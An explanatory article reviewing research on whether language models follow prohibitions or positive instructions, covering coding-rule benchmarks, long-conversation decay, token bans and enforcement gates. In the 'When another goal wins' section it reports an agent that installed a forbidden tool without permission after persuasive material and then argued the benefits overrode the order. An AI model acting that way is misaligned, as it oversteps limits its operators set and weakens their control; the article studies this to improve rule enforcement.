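*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models broke rules that forbid something or set a maximum 20.8% of the time, and rules that require something or set a minimum 23.8% of the time. The two groups of rules differ in content, so this is not a matched test, but the results give no sign that prohibitions are harder to follow overall.

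Huang and colleagues also ran tasks with certain rules left out to see what models do by default. Depending on the model, compliance was 72 to 86% across all the rules, but only 66 to 79% for rules that opposed the default behavior. A ban on something a model would never do always counts as a success, so overall compliance rates overstate how well models follow rules. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a language model judged most of the results and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample.

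*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched their default behavior, and that compliance was 9.3 points lower when the rules went against it. As with the forbidden words that Qwen was otherwise most likely to use, the strength of the competing tendency affects compliance.

Counts of breaches can also mislead, because they can combine different kinds of failure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 cases in which 15 models failed to write without a certain letter. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, the model declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. Only the other 50 were attempts at the task that broke the rule, compared with 566 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628 failures. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rule by restating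 it in 46 of its 146 failures.

### Long conversations

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested how well a model follows eight formatting rules as a conversation grows. The model helps to debug a web application. On its second turn it reads a file containing the rules, and later it has to write a detailed incident report. The table gives the share of reports that followed six of the rules, for requests made on turn 5 and on turn 25.

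| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use "I", "my" or "me" | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
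| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the prohibitions in the table held up well, and Qwen failed from the start to add the closing marker, which was a requirement. These results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. The steepest declines were for the rules against bullet points and code blocks, which models habitually use in technical reports, so a long text may weaken a rule most when the model already has a strong tendency to break it.

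More text can have this effect even when the number of turns stays the same. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, reduced compliance with the bullet-point rule on turn 5 from 60% to 10% in Qwen and from 73% to 50% in Mistral. Length may not be the only cause, because in two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length had much less effect than the cloud-computing ones.

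The model may also keep including the incident number because each reply that includes it is an example to copy, which is unrelated to the word "not". A reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the rule against them, and once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this copying from the rule losing influence. Comparing "never use bullet points" with "write in full paragraphs" over the same conversation would be a fairer test of prohibitions against requirements.

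Gamage recommends repeating the rule at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. These intervals are based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below half, so a rule that matters for safety would need repeating sooner.

### When another goal wins

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models follow a constraint in the system prompt when the user asks for the opposite. Models followed a simply worded constraint in 78.3% of cases on average. When the constraint more explicitly rejected attempts to override it, the average rose to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B went from 33.1% to 70.6%. Many of the original breaches therefore probably happened because models gave the user's request priority. A clearer statement of the constraint's priority should have made less difference if models had misread the constraint itself.

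More emphasis does not always help. The strictest version of the constraint lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%.

A prohibition can conflict with an agent's other instructions even when no user asks for anything forbidden. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was told to be resourceful and improve the system, but also not to install a particular tool. After someone forwarded it material that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent installed the tool without waiting for permission. When asked about this later, it replied that the benefits were so high that they "surely" invalidated the earlier order to stand down.

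That reply suggests that the agent had neither misread nor lost the prohibition. It is weak evidence by itself, because a model's later explanation may not describe what caused its decision. The paper also treats the conflict as a real ambiguity, since nothing in the system enforced which instruction took priority.

### Training a model to avoid a topic

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that tested a version of the white bear idea in chatbots. Models were told to avoid one topic and talk about a related one instead. For example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities was told not to bring up American ones. The test conversations led towards the forbidden topic, and in some the user asked about it directly.

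| Model | Raised the topic with no instruction | Raised the topic when told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no effect on the larger OpenHermes model and may have made the smaller one slightly worse, but it did help Llama 2 and GPT-4. The OpenHermes models sometimes answered a question about the forbidden topic, then apologized and said they were not allowed to discuss it. In those cases they had evidently registered the prohibition but did not apply it in time.

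Castricato and colleagues generated about 162,000 training conversations in which a chatbot ends up mentioning a forbidden topic. The language model that wrote them then criticized each final reply and rewrote it without the topic. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train OpenHermes to favor the rewritten reply over the original. Unlike ALiT, which amplifies a model's existing response to "not", this method trains the model on complete replies that obey the rule.

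The trained models did about as well as GPT-4 on pairs of topics that were not in the training data. Without the instruction, they still raised the topic 34% of the time, so they had learned to follow the prohibition rather than just becoming more reluctant to discuss certain subjects.

### Is it better to say what to do instead?

Developers often advise people to replace prohibitions with positive instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current Claude models, recommends telling Claude "what to do instead of what not to do". For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown" (markdown is the code for headings, lists and bold type) with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". The guide gives examples but no measurements to support this advice.

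Anthropic's prompting guide still uses some prohibitions. One of its sample prompts contains "DO NOT use ordered lists", and another part of the guide recommends giving a reason for a prohibition. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a version that keeps the word "never" but explains that software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, varied the wording of a rule without changing its meaning. They asked models to answer 100 short requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows average compliance for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 8 as the example.

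| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly 8 words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than 8 words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than 8 words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than 8 | 28.9% |

The plain positive wording did about 10 points better than "do not" and "never". But "Do not fail to" did as well as the positive wording, so a negative word doesn't necessarily reduce compliance. Of the six wordings, only the three best contain the phrase "exactly 8 words". The rule may be easier for a model to follow when it states the target in a single phrase, whatever the surrounding words.

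Another comparison on nine of the models supports this idea. A positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the standard positive wording and 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than". Moving the number therefore lowered the score almost as much as changing the wording to "avoid". Zhan and colleagues also found a different direction of effect for a rule about data formatting.

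How often coding agents follow a rule depends a lot on the model. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, requiring the agent to put a certain comment in every function it added or changed. The table gives the share of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

| Model | "Add the comment..." | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify a function, add..." | "Never add or modify a function without..." |
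|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The gap between the direct instruction and the one with "never" was 54 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but for Claude Opus 5 it could be due to chance. The open models rarely complied with any version, so the wording was not their main problem. Giving a reason tripled compliance in GPT-oss-120B but lowered it by 22 points in Claude Sonnet 5, so these results give mixed support to the advice to explain a rule.

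The sentence with "never" is an unusual prohibition, because "never... without" is a double negative that requires the agent to do something. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence of each type. Their result is a good reason to avoid that construction, but it does not show that agents would ignore a simple ban such as "Never delete this file".

An agent can also follow an instruction and do worse work as a result. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how rules affect a coding agent's success at its tasks. Every rule that helped on its own was a prohibition, and every rule that did harm was a positive instruction. Rewriting all prohibitions as positive instructions might therefore improve compliance but worsen results.

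None of these comparisons tests category-level wording. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Do not mention any cities", so that the prompt doesn't prime the word by naming it, but did not test this. Rana expects such changes to help only when naming the word makes it more likely, which was true of about a quarter of the failures in that study. The new rule also forbids all other cities, such as London and Rome.

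### When the permitted set is large

A positive instruction can replace a prohibition exactly when the prohibition leaves few alternatives. If a chatbot works only in English and French, "Reply in English" means the same as "Do not reply in French" and specifies what the model should do.

Suppose instead that an agent is working in a folder with 400 files and must not change one of them, payroll.csv. "Do not edit payroll.csv" lets the agent edit the other 399. A positive version might be "Edit only report.py and test_report.py", but this forbids another 397 files for no reason. If the error it needs to fix is in config.py, the agent has to break the rule or leave the error in place. "Edit any file except payroll.csv" avoids this problem, but it is still an exclusion and still names the file.

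Keeping the prohibition and adding an alternative is often better. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from coding agents' past mistakes and writes them in a format with separate entries for when the rule applies, what not to do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. In this format, the payroll rule might become: "When correcting the report, do not edit payroll.csv unless the user asks for a change to the salary data. Instead, make the correction in a copy." The agent can still edit the other 399 files, and it has an instruction to follow if the salary figures seem wrong. It may still break the rule, since the OpenHermes models were also given an alternative and raised the forbidden topic anyway.

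### Enforcing a rule from outside the model

Software can also enforce a prohibition without relying on the model to follow it. The most direct way is to set a token's logit to minus infinity before picking the next token. That token's probability is then zero, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion.

But a banned token is not the same as a banned word. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it and for different capitalizations, and a model can also build a word out of smaller pieces. Suppose that a model is about to name the capital of France, with these invented probabilities:

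| Next token | No ban | First token banned | First three tokens banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" with a space before it | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| "Paris" without the space | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| "Par", which the model would follow with "is" | 3% | 30% | 0% |
| "Lyon" | 2% | 20% | 67% |
| "the", as in "the City of Light" | 1% | 10% | 33% |

After the software bans the usual token for "Paris", the model still writes the word 70% of the time using other tokens. Banning all three tokens stops this, but the most likely reply is then "Lyon", which is false. The ban on "Par" could also block harmless words, such as "Parliament", if the model spells them with that token. The model can still reveal the answer by writing "the City of Light", which matters if the aim was to keep a secret but not if it was only to avoid a word.

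Candussio and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they used token bans in the game Taboo. They banned every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related form. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and tokens that begin unrelated words.

They also tried a more precise method that waits until the model has finished a word. If the word is on the list, the software goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue. This blocks "Par" followed by "is" without banning "Parliament", though it still can't block paraphrases.

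| | Instruction in the prompt | Tokens banned in advance | Finished words checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The figures are the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game. Nearly all the remaining failures under the two kinds of ban were descriptions that used the word being described, which the software had not blocked. This is why GPT-oss-20B with reasoning did worse with the bans than with a simple instruction. People guessed the word more often from descriptions written under a ban (38%) than from those written under an instruction (23%), perhaps because the bans pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases.

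Another approach is to check the finished output and rewrite it if it breaks a rule. This suits rules that apply to a whole reply or a whole piece of code. *TellOnce* (2026) compares coding agents that are only given the relevant rules as text with agents whose work is also checked and repaired. On one benchmark, repair reduced violations from 49.8% to 34.7% for Luna, from 55.5% to 39.2% for Sol and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Haiku. Choosing only the rules relevant to each task, without checking, reduced violations by no more than 5 percentage points in any test. Even with repair, about 70 to 80% of the violations remained.

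When a prohibition covers an action, software can enforce it by refusing to carry out the command. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) calls this a gate and compares it with a file of written rules. With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five attempts, which came from one agent. An error left the gate switched on at three of the study's four boundaries, so the study could not measure how often the rules file alone would have stopped such actions there.

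A gate works whether the agent misread the rule, forgot it or decided that something else was more important. It would have stopped the agent that installed the forbidden tool, unless that agent had another way to install it. But a gate works only if software can recognize what is forbidden. Software can recognize an installation command or a change to payroll.csv, but it can't recognize a breach of "Do not hint at the merger", so compliance with that rule still depends on the model or on another model that reads its replies.
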